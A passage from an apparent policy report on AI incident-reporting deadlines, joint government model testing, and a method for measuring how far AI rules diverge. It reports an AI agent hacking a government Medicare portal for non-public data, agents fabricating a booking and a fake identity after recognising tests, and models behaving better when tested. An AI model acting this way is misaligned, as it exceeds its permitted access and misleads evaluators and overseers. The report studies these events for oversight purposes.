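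New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred, according to the wording quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Illinois also allows 72 hours (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*), but starting when the developer learns of the incident, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. A company that spots warning signs and takes two weeks to confirm them could therefore be on time in New York and arguably late in Illinois.

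### A break-in with no casualties

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, 2027 that one of its agents has broken into a government database. The agent read some program files and copied unpublished statistics, but it damaged nothing and accessed no personal data. The agent's model exceeds every compute threshold, and the developer sells it in all of these places and has signed the EU code.

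The EU's AI Office should probably receive a report of the break-in by the end of Monday, March 8, under the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches. The rule may not apply, because a break-in that did no damage may not count as "serious". It also may not apply if the agent was an unreleased model, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the agent had caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the report would have been due by the end of Friday, March 5.

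The developer wouldn't have to report the incident to California, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. It probably wouldn't have to report to New York or Illinois either, since their definitions are close to California's. If the incident did qualify, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 6, and to California by March 18.

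In China, the officials who run the database would have to report. If they found out at the same moment as the developer, a central ministry's staff would have until 11 a.m. to tell the ministry's own cyberspace office, and a local agency would have until 1 p.m. to tell the provincial cyberspace office. If the database were critical infrastructure, they would have until 10 a.m. to tell the police and the body that oversees that sector. These deadlines apply only if the damage was bad enough to require a report, which is doubtful here. They are the shortest of any regime in the table, but they don't start until the victim notices the incident.

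In South Korea, the developer would have no reporting deadline. If the agent had hacked a company's online service instead of a government database, that company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it.

### The Medicare breach

A very similar incident happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

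OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84, because it was still June 18 in the United States when the breach happened.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. So the company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the Australian government.

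Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report. The EU's five-day deadline would have required notice by August 17, more than three weeks before it came, and a 72-hour deadline would have required it by August 15. California's deadline would have made no difference, because its definition of an incident doesn't cover a harmless break-in. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found out, because every deadline starts when the company learns of the incident.

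The delay left a security hole open on a government server for about a month after OpenAI knew of it. The direct harm was minor, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has said, but that was luck. Anyone else who found the hole could have used it, and the agency had no reason to look for it.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the company had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The EU code deals with this problem by asking for a short first report and a full explanation later.

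The government was slow too. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The news took nine days to reach both the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A reporting deadline for companies does little good unless the law also names an office that will read the reports at once.

Australia announced its response on November 10, accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Agreeing to consider a requirement doesn't commit the government to much, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no rule or start date.

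The government's own plans go further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Legislation could follow in 2027. The recommendation covers misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents but doesn't mention injuries, so an Australian law along those lines would be closer to the EU's code than to California's statute.

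Ministers are also considering a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. That might make companies more careful, but fear of prosecution may make them slower to decide that an incident is reportable.

### A common form

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has made the most developed attempt at a common incident report. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed a form with 29 items. They collected 88 candidates from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, then kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven items are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

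The date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer are all optional, which makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a victim may not know which model was responsible. A regulator would need to make these fields compulsory, and the framework allows this.

The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Its reporting form accepts both, so the Medicare breach would qualify at least as a hazard. But the framework standardizes only the content of reports. It doesn't require anyone to file one, and it sets no deadline and names no authority to receive them.

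Perset and colleagues argued that countries should agree on a reporting form before writing their laws, because aligning them afterwards would be costly. Officials from the European Commission and two US government bodies helped lead the expert group behind the framework. But California enacted its own form almost seven months after the framework came out. California requires reports to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

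Reports under the EU code cover much more than California's form. According to the Future of Life Institute, they include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective actions and the root cause. China's form also covers harm, response and likely cause. The requirements of California, the EU, China and the OECD share little beyond when the incident happened, what happened and how serious it was, and the OECD makes the date optional. A company could fill in California's form from its EU report in a few minutes, but California's form wouldn't contain enough information to complete the EU report.

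### Passing reports between governments

In the United States, a single incident report may eventually satisfy several authorities. New York's new office can approve federal rules as an alternative way to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois must list any federal rules that are at least equivalent to its own, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, and California's law has a similar provision. This would extend the fourth level of convergence, acceptance of each other's results, to reporting. These provisions have no effect yet because there is no federal reporting duty for the states to accept.

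There are fewer legal provisions for sharing incident reports across borders. California can send an incident report to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments. Illinois plans to publish only anonymized totals, without trade secrets or anything that would compromise national security.

Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. If an OpenAI agent broke into a French ministry, the Commission could pass the company's report to Australian regulators under such an agreement. A report filed in California would have to go through the US federal government. The US and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it connects the two governments and places no duty on companies.

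## Shared evaluation methods and the network of AI institutes

Test results are harder for governments to share than incident reports, which a government can use without agreeing with the other country on how to measure a model. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, so an official who receives a foreign result needs to know how the testers got it. Since 2024, nine countries and the EU have worked on common methods through a network of AI institutes. They now broadly agree on how to run one kind of test, but no member appears to have accepted another's result in place of its own.

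### One math test, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a set of school math problems called GSM8K. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British test and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

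The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different scripts to extract the final number from the model's text. If a limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, or a script accepts only "18" and the model writes "$18.00", a correct solution counts as wrong. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Britain's stayed 1.6 points below the United States', a gap slightly larger than the two teams' margins of error could explain.

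On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the teams deliberately differed in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. The American team let the model reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 for the Singaporean team, which included four examples, and 73.3 for the British team, which included none. All three scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get and the American one to what a determined user would get. A law concerned with weapons needs something like the American score, because an attacker would also work to get the most out of the model.

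Testing agents, which act through tools such as a command line, requires more settings. Testers must agree on which tools the agent gets, how many attempts it may make and how much text it may produce. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise on hacking puzzles in which the institutes fixed all of these settings. Each model got ten attempts per puzzle. On 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A laboratory that counts a puzzle as solved after one success in ten would report a far higher score than one that averages all ten attempts.

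### The ten members and what they do

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the American and British institutes had already done. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK is its coordinator for 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

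China is not a member. It has a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched in early 2025. An invitation looks unlikely while the United States lists among its aims promoting technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as it did in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

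An institute can belong to the network without being able to test a model by itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each member did in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but a lead institute ran and scored them with its own tools. The United States skipped that exercise. The third exercise, from July 2025, is the latest published one that Adan and colleagues found.

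These roles limit how much institutes can rely on each other's results. An institute that can't rerun a test has to trust a foreign result or ignore it.

### What the joint tests found

Singapore led the multilingual exercise in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Both an AI model and people fluent in each language graded the answers.

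On average, the human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader had passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

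A translated test was not always valid in another country. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which is still in copyright in Britain but has been free to copy in Canada since 2016. The Canadian graders considered prompts like this one invalid. A shared test of illegal requests needs either the same law in every country or a separate answer key for each.

The agent exercise had two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents behaved safely in about 46 and 23 percent of tasks. These rates were well below those in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks were different. AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Adan and colleagues point out that the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi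 and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which isn't a member of the network.

Some good safety scores resulted from agents' lack of skill. One agent scored 8 percentage points higher at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators concluded that this was because it was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

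Britain led the other part, on hacking puzzles, with the EU's AI Office and Australia also running models. The teams changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the text limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) hardly helped. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone writing a standard, but the teams tested only two openly released models, and a stronger model might have used the longer limit well. The teams also found plain mistakes, such as a task that called a file encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, which made four of ten attempts fail.

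A smaller test by Singapore and South Korea provides the best evidence on whether two laboratories can reproduce each other's results. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee without forwarding a predecessor's passwords. Both institutes used the same tasks, models, AI grader and scoring rules, and ran each task ten times, but each built its own software for running the test.

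On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent finished 58.3 percent of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's laboratory but only 35.0 percent in South Korea's. With 60 runs in each laboratory, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of it came from correctness, because the agent was fully safe in at least 98 percent of runs in both places. The two laboratories ranked the three agents in the same order on this combined measure, for both institutes' sets of tasks. Laboratories can therefore probably agree on which model is safer well before they can agree on a score, but a legal pass mark would require agreement on the score.

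### The July 2026 guide

The network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests that software or another AI model can grade, and is intended for evaluators outside the companies that build the models. It draws on a NIST draft about automated benchmark tests.

The main recommendations are practical:

- Use the same grading rules for every model. Prompts may differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do.
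- Use separate questions for tuning the prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, try two to five questions by hand, tune on 70 to 80 percent of the rest, and keep 20 to 30 percent unseen until the end.
- Repeat each question, report the uncertainty and check AI graders against people on a sample.
- Keep full transcripts, and record the model version, the settings, the version of the test code and the company hosting the model. Two hosts can serve what is nominally the same model with materially different abilities.

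With such records, the three teams in the 2024 exercise could have traced the gap in their math scores much sooner. But the network asks evaluators to choose and justify their settings and doesn't prescribe values, so the American and British teams could both have followed the guide on the reading test and still reported different scores, 82.7 and 73.3.

The guide also leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk. It excludes tests of agents, deliberate attacks on safeguards, assessments that need expert judgment, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies with human volunteers. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret a result.

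Some questions remain open, including whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough and what evaluators with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the network's members listed five open questions in February 2026 and had written about three of them by July. Singapore covered how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it. Canada argued for openness about methods but would withhold weapons and cyber data. France advised first working out which decision depends on the result, and starting with light tests. These are the views of individual members. The other two questions are whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would happen, and how far report templates may vary. The members plan to work on agents next.

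### What bilateral agreements let governments share

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on October 13, 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information on model capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They can send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also want interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Recognizing a practice does not mean accepting another country's test results, but it is a step in that direction.

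Singapore signed a memorandum with Anthropic the next day. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* that the memorandum provides for technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models. The government can therefore learn how Anthropic tests its models, but it doesn't get priority access to unreleased ones, so it will usually have to wait for a model's release to run its own checks.

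The United States and Britain agreed in 2024 to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to test models together. That November, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the first results, which were for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" and given their findings to Anthropic before release, but only the American institute published results on biology. In December they reported a joint test of OpenAI's o1, done during a short period of early access, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The two institutes have since written joint guidance on reading test transcripts. In September 2026, however, the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI, so methods are evidently easier to share than models.

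### Formal standards and accredited testers

Standards bodies also write rules for AI, and in Europe these can have legal force. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonized standards for the AI Act, which are standards written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's official journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk applications, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the rules on those applications. No harmonized standard exists yet for frontier models, and the Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until one does.

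China and the United States both take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how a company should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews risks. Auditors can certify companies against it, and Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a management process but doesn't provide test results for its models. The committee is also working on standards for testing AI, which are probably the most likely route to a shared testing method that includes China. This route is slow, since an international standard typically takes about three years.

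China has gone furthest in tying its testing method to a binding procedure. In November 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 technical document on testing public chatbots. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators expect companies to meet it when they file a service for approval. The 2024 document left companies to write their own test questions, so two Chinese laboratories could test the same model under the same rules and disagree on whether it passed.

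Accreditation could help authorities trust foreign laboratories. To accredit a laboratory, an official body inspects its staff and procedures and certifies that it can run a particular test competently. Singapore has been preparing to accredit firms that test AI, and in 2025 it paired specialist testers with companies that use AI in their products. Singapore's accreditation body already belongs to an international arrangement whose members accept one another's accredited laboratories in fields such as chemical analysis. Extending the arrangement to AI would require a test method precise enough for inspectors to check a laboratory against, and the network's guide is not that precise.

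### How far this reaches on the four levels

The network's members clearly share goals, the first level of convergence. They have not reached the second level, shared duties, because the network imposes none. They have started on the third, shared test methods. They agree on how to run automatically graded tests of ability, but not on which questions to ask, which settings to use or what score is too dangerous.

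No binding rule in the EU, the American states, China or South Korea appears to cite a network method, but the network's guide refers to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

The guide could still affect how two laws are applied. The AI Act requires tests that reflect the state of the art. The EU's AI Office, which enforces that duty, is a member of the network and could treat the guide as evidence of the state of the art. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks. If a developer's framework said that it follows the network's guide, the attorney general could sue the developer for failing to do so.

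No countries have yet reached the fourth level, accepting each other's test results. Even Singapore and South Korea each ran all 12 tasks themselves, although they did so to compare laboratories. The AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to assess products for the European market if their country has an agreement with the EU, but only for high-risk applications.

### Tests that models can recognize

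A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the Singapore–South Korea exercise, an agent that couldn't open a flight-booking website treated the task as a demonstration, made up a reservation and prepared to add the flights to the user's calendar. In the network's agent exercise, one agent filled in a Social Security application with a fake identity and added advice on using "such simulations" responsibly.

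These agents wrote that they had noticed they were being tested. The network recommends reporting such remarks alongside the score, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and there is no settled way to measure that.

Two laboratories that follow a common standard can get the same wrong result. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, both laboratories will record the same misleadingly good score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly contained software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. European regulators now measure emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory.

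For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a realistic test with questions the model has never seen, which makes a shared method difficult. Every institute that holds the questions adds to the risk that they will leak into training data, and models can learn to recognize a test that all members publish. Governments could instead standardize the grading and let each institute write its own questions in private. They would then need a way to show that different institutes' questions are equally hard and realistic. They would also need a rule for doubtful results. If a foreign laboratory reports that a model mentioned being tested in 2 percent of transcripts, the authority receiving the report has no agreed method for deciding whether to rely on the score.

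## Measuring how far apart the rules are

Most comparisons of AI laws list what the laws share and judge whether they are converging. A number is more useful because anyone can recalculate it a year later and see whether it has changed. Political scientists have measured convergence this way for other kinds of policy, but the answer depends heavily on the formula. *Is there convergence in convergence research?* (Heichel, Pape and Sommerer, 2005) reviewed the field and found that studies often disagreed about how much convergence there was, partly because they used different methods and covered different countries, policies and periods.

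### Three kinds of convergence

Researchers use Greek letters for the different ways in which policies can become more similar:

- Sigma convergence is a falling spread. The standard deviation, a measure of how far countries lie from their average, gets smaller. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, use this measure.
- Beta convergence is laggards catching up. Countries with weak rules strengthen them faster than the leaders do.
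- Delta convergence is approach to a model. Countries move closer to one reference policy, such as that of the best performer.

Holzinger (2006) points out in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* that one kind of convergence can occur without the others. Most laggards can catch up while the overall spread grows, for instance because one country stays where it was. Convergence also doesn't show whether rules are becoming stricter or looser, since countries that all abolished testing would converge too.

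### Turning laws into codes

Holzinger's own solution is to compare countries two at a time. Her team studied 40 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. A pair scored 1 on a policy if both countries had it and 0 if not. For numerical limits, such as the zinc a factory may discharge, the score depended on how far apart the two limits were. A similar method works for AI rules, measuring distance instead of similarity:

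1. Choose K features of the rules and decide what earns a 1, a 0.5 or a 0 on each.
2. Score every jurisdiction. Call jurisdiction i's score on feature k x_ik.
3. For jurisdictions i and j, take the difference on each feature, ignore its sign, and average over the features: d_ij = (1/K) × Σ |x_ik − x_jk|. The result is 0 if the two match on everything and 1 if they are at opposite ends on everything.
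4. Average the distances over all pairs. Five jurisdictions make ten pairs.
5. Sort the jurisdictions into groups and compare the average distance inside groups with the average between them. If the first is much smaller, the groups are blocs.

The table applies this to five jurisdictions as their law stood in December 2026.

| Feature | How to score it | EU | California | Britain | China | South Korea |
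|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | 1: developer must assess the model; 0.5: developer must follow its own plan; 0: no duty | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Power over release | 1: clearance before launch; 0.5: orders afterwards; 0: neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophic risks | 1: rules name weapons or loss of control; 0: they don't | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who gets results | 1: the public; 0.5: a regulator; 0: nobody has a right to them | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
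| Incident reports | 1: AI developers must report serious incidents; 0.5: illegal content only; 0: no AI-specific duty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Test method | 1: official method with pass marks; 0.5: law requires state-of-the-art methods; 0: developer chooses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Britain scores only zeros, despite its active testing institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in British law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve binding AI provisions in Britain, all in two laws on online safety and crime, but none of the twelve puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. It also finds that South Korea's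 act names no catastrophic risk and sets up no channel for reporting incidents, which explains two of the country's zeros.

Some codes are debatable, such as the EU's 1 for incident reports, since the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models no deadline in days. Changing it to 0.5 would raise the EU's distance from California from 0.33 to 0.42. The table also leaves out compute thresholds, because Britain has none and China's rules cover public services of any size. Even California and South Korea, which both use 10^26 FLOP, don't cover the same models, because the Korean decree applies only to state-of-the-art models with severe risks.

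### The distances

The EU and California differ by 0.5 on four features and agree on the other two, so their average difference across the six is 2/6, or 0.33. The first column of results gives this average for every pair.

The next two columns change the weights. Each counts the differences on two features twice and divides the total by 8 instead of 6. One doubles the duty to test and the power over release, which might suit someone who cares most about whether a state can control a launch. The other doubles catastrophic risks and incident reports, for someone who cares most about which dangers the rules address. The last column returns to equal weights but treats two jurisdictions that both score 0 on a feature as completely different on it.

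| Pair | Equal weights | State control doubled | Dangers doubled | Two zeros count as different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–California | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| EU–Britain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| EU–China | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| EU–South Korea | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| California–Britain | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| California–China | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| California–South Korea | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
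| Britain–China | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Britain–South Korea | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| China–South Korea | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

In every column, California and China are far apart, as are the EU and Britain, while the EU and California are fairly close. But whether the EU is closer to California or to South Korea depends on the weights, as does Britain's distance from South Korea, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.83.

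### Blocs that depend on the weights

There are 15 ways to split five jurisdictions into two groups. For each column, the next table shows the split with the largest difference between the average distance within groups and the average distance between groups.

| Version | Widest split | Inside groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | EU, California / Britain, China, South Korea | 0.42 | 0.58 |
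| State control doubled | EU, China, South Korea / California, Britain | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Dangers doubled | EU, California / Britain, China, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Two zeros count as different | Britain / the other four | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Anyone who claims to find two blocs in the data should also have to state the weights used. In all four versions, China and South Korea are in the same bloc, and Britain and the EU are in different blocs.

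The four democratic jurisdictions are about as far from one another as they are from China. With equal weights, they are 0.50 apart on average and 0.54 from China. If two zeros count as different, they are closer to China (0.63) than to one another (0.67). These distances don't show that the EU and China could easily accept each other's tests, because the codes record only whether a test method exists, and two official methods can test for entirely different failures. The distances are useful for judging the second level of convergence, shared duties, but of little use for judging the third and fourth.

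As Holzinger and Knill noticed, a bloc can also converge on a point far from other countries, so that its members become more similar while variation across the whole sample grows. An average over all pairs can hide this, so the figures within and between blocs should appear next to it.

### Countries with no rules look alike

Holzinger showed that whether policies appear to converge can depend on how researchers count missing policies. In 1970 most of the 24 countries had hardly any environmental policy. When she counted two countries without a policy as similar, overall similarity fell from 0.82 in 1970 to 0.74 in 2000, so three decades of new environmental law appeared to have caused slight divergence. When she counted them as dissimilar, similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.65. She argued that the second method describes what happened much better.

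The same thing happens with AI. At the end of 2023, China was the only one of the five jurisdictions with rules of this kind in force, and it had not yet published its test method. Its scores, in the order of the table above, would have been 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The other four would have scored 0 on all six features. In the table below, strictness is a jurisdiction's average score across the six features.

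| Measure | End of 2023 | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, two zeros count as alike | 0.20 | 0.52 | Divergence |
| Average distance, two zeros count as different | 0.93 | 0.65 | Convergence |
| Standard deviation of strictness | 0.20 | 0.27 | Divergence |
| Standard deviation divided by the mean | 2.0 | 0.58 | Convergence |
| Other four's average distance from the EU's present rules | 0.67 | 0.48 | Convergence |

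The third and fourth rows both measure sigma convergence in standard ways, but they give different results because the mean rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The spread widened somewhat but is now much smaller relative to the mean. Beta convergence is clearer. The EU, California and South Korea all started at 0 and gained more than China, and the EU overtook it. Britain's score did not change. The last row measures delta convergence, with the EU as the model. It doesn't prove that the others copied the EU, and CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules to people and ideas moving in both directions.

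Counting two zeros as different can overstate how far apart the rules are. New York's law gets the same codes as California's, so the two should be 0 apart, but counting this way puts them 0.33 apart because neither state can block a release or prescribes a method. The US federal government and Britain, which both test by agreement, would be 1 apart if two zeros count as different and 0 apart if they count as the same. A shared zero is also a real similarity when lawmakers chose to leave the power out, as New York's did when they removed a ban on risky releases from their bill.

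A cautious analyst would therefore call a change convergence only if both versions of the average fall. South Korea is a possible test case. Schwab and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 it was consulting on a draft notice for developers above its compute threshold. If the final notice requires those developers to report serious incidents, South Korea's code for that feature will change from 0 to 1. Its distance from the EU will fall from 0.42 to 0.25, and the overall average will fall from 0.52 to 0.50, or from 0.65 to 0.62 with zeros counted as different.

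### Choosing countries and features

Small changes in the sample can reverse a result. In Holzinger's data on sulphur in gas oil, 17 countries diverged as a group between 1990 and 2000, but the 16 other than Bulgaria converged strongly. For AI, the easiest mistake is to count American states as separate jurisdictions. Adding New York and Illinois, both coded the same as California, would cut the average distance from 0.52 to 0.46 even if no government changed a rule.

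Broad features also converge sooner than precise ones. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger found in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence* that the average policy in the same data spread from 11 percent of countries in 1970 to 78 percent in 2000. On Holzinger's scale, convergence during the 1990s was 0.51 for having a policy at all, 0.36 for the type of instrument and 0.18 for the exact limits. An analyst who codes only whether a testing duty exists will probably find more convergence than one who codes thresholds and pass marks.

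### Law on paper and law in practice

These codes describe legal texts. Holzinger and Knill distinguish the policies governments adopt from the effects of those policies, and warn that adopting a program is a poor predictor of whether it is carried out. South Korea and the EU both get a 1 for the duty to test, but the EU's fines are far larger, and South Korea isn't imposing any yet. In California, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it was too early to assess in detail how the EU, South Korean and Californian requirements would affect risk management.

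Guidance without legal force can also be mandatory in practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank risks losing its license if it ignores the central bank's nonbinding guidance on AI. Coding rules only by their legal form would make both countries look more similar than they are to countries where companies are free to ignore guidance.

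Countries with different laws can also have similar testing practices. Developers give Britain's AISI some of their models to test for dangerous capabilities, and a company that sells the same model in the EU has to assess it anyway. If Britain's codes for the duty to test and for catastrophic risks were 1, to reflect what happens to such a model, Britain's distance from the EU would fall from 0.75 to 0.42. A separate table for practice would show this, but its codes would be harder to check because companies can stop cooperating without public notice.

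### Datasets that code AI laws

Schwab and colleagues have built the most useful dataset for measuring these differences. It covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan, and breaks 101 legal and policy documents into 382 provisions as of July 30, 2026. It also records 205 cases in which the researchers searched for a rule and found none, so users can distinguish these from rules the researchers didn't look for. They concluded that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the 20 address at least three of the four areas studied, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only two are binding and apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

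The dataset excludes the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, so it tends to make the EU's rules look complete, as its creators acknowledge. It also counts reporting duties only for harm that has occurred, so it would miss a law that requires reporting near misses.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China. It scores each country's whole set of policies as of a fixed date and ties every score to a specific provision. It also keeps legal force separate from detail, which would prevent a detailed voluntary guide from being scored like a strict law. The scores rate how well a country's policies are designed. Two countries with quite different rules could get the same score, so the difference between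 their scores doesn't measure how different their laws are.

That problem is worse for the big international indexes. Prabhakar and colleagues list the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, and the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 governments. Both mix rules with other measures, such as government capacity or evidence of implementation. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator gives too little detail about the rules. According to Schwab and colleagues, inventories of its kind often record which policies a country has but not what duties those policies impose or on whom.

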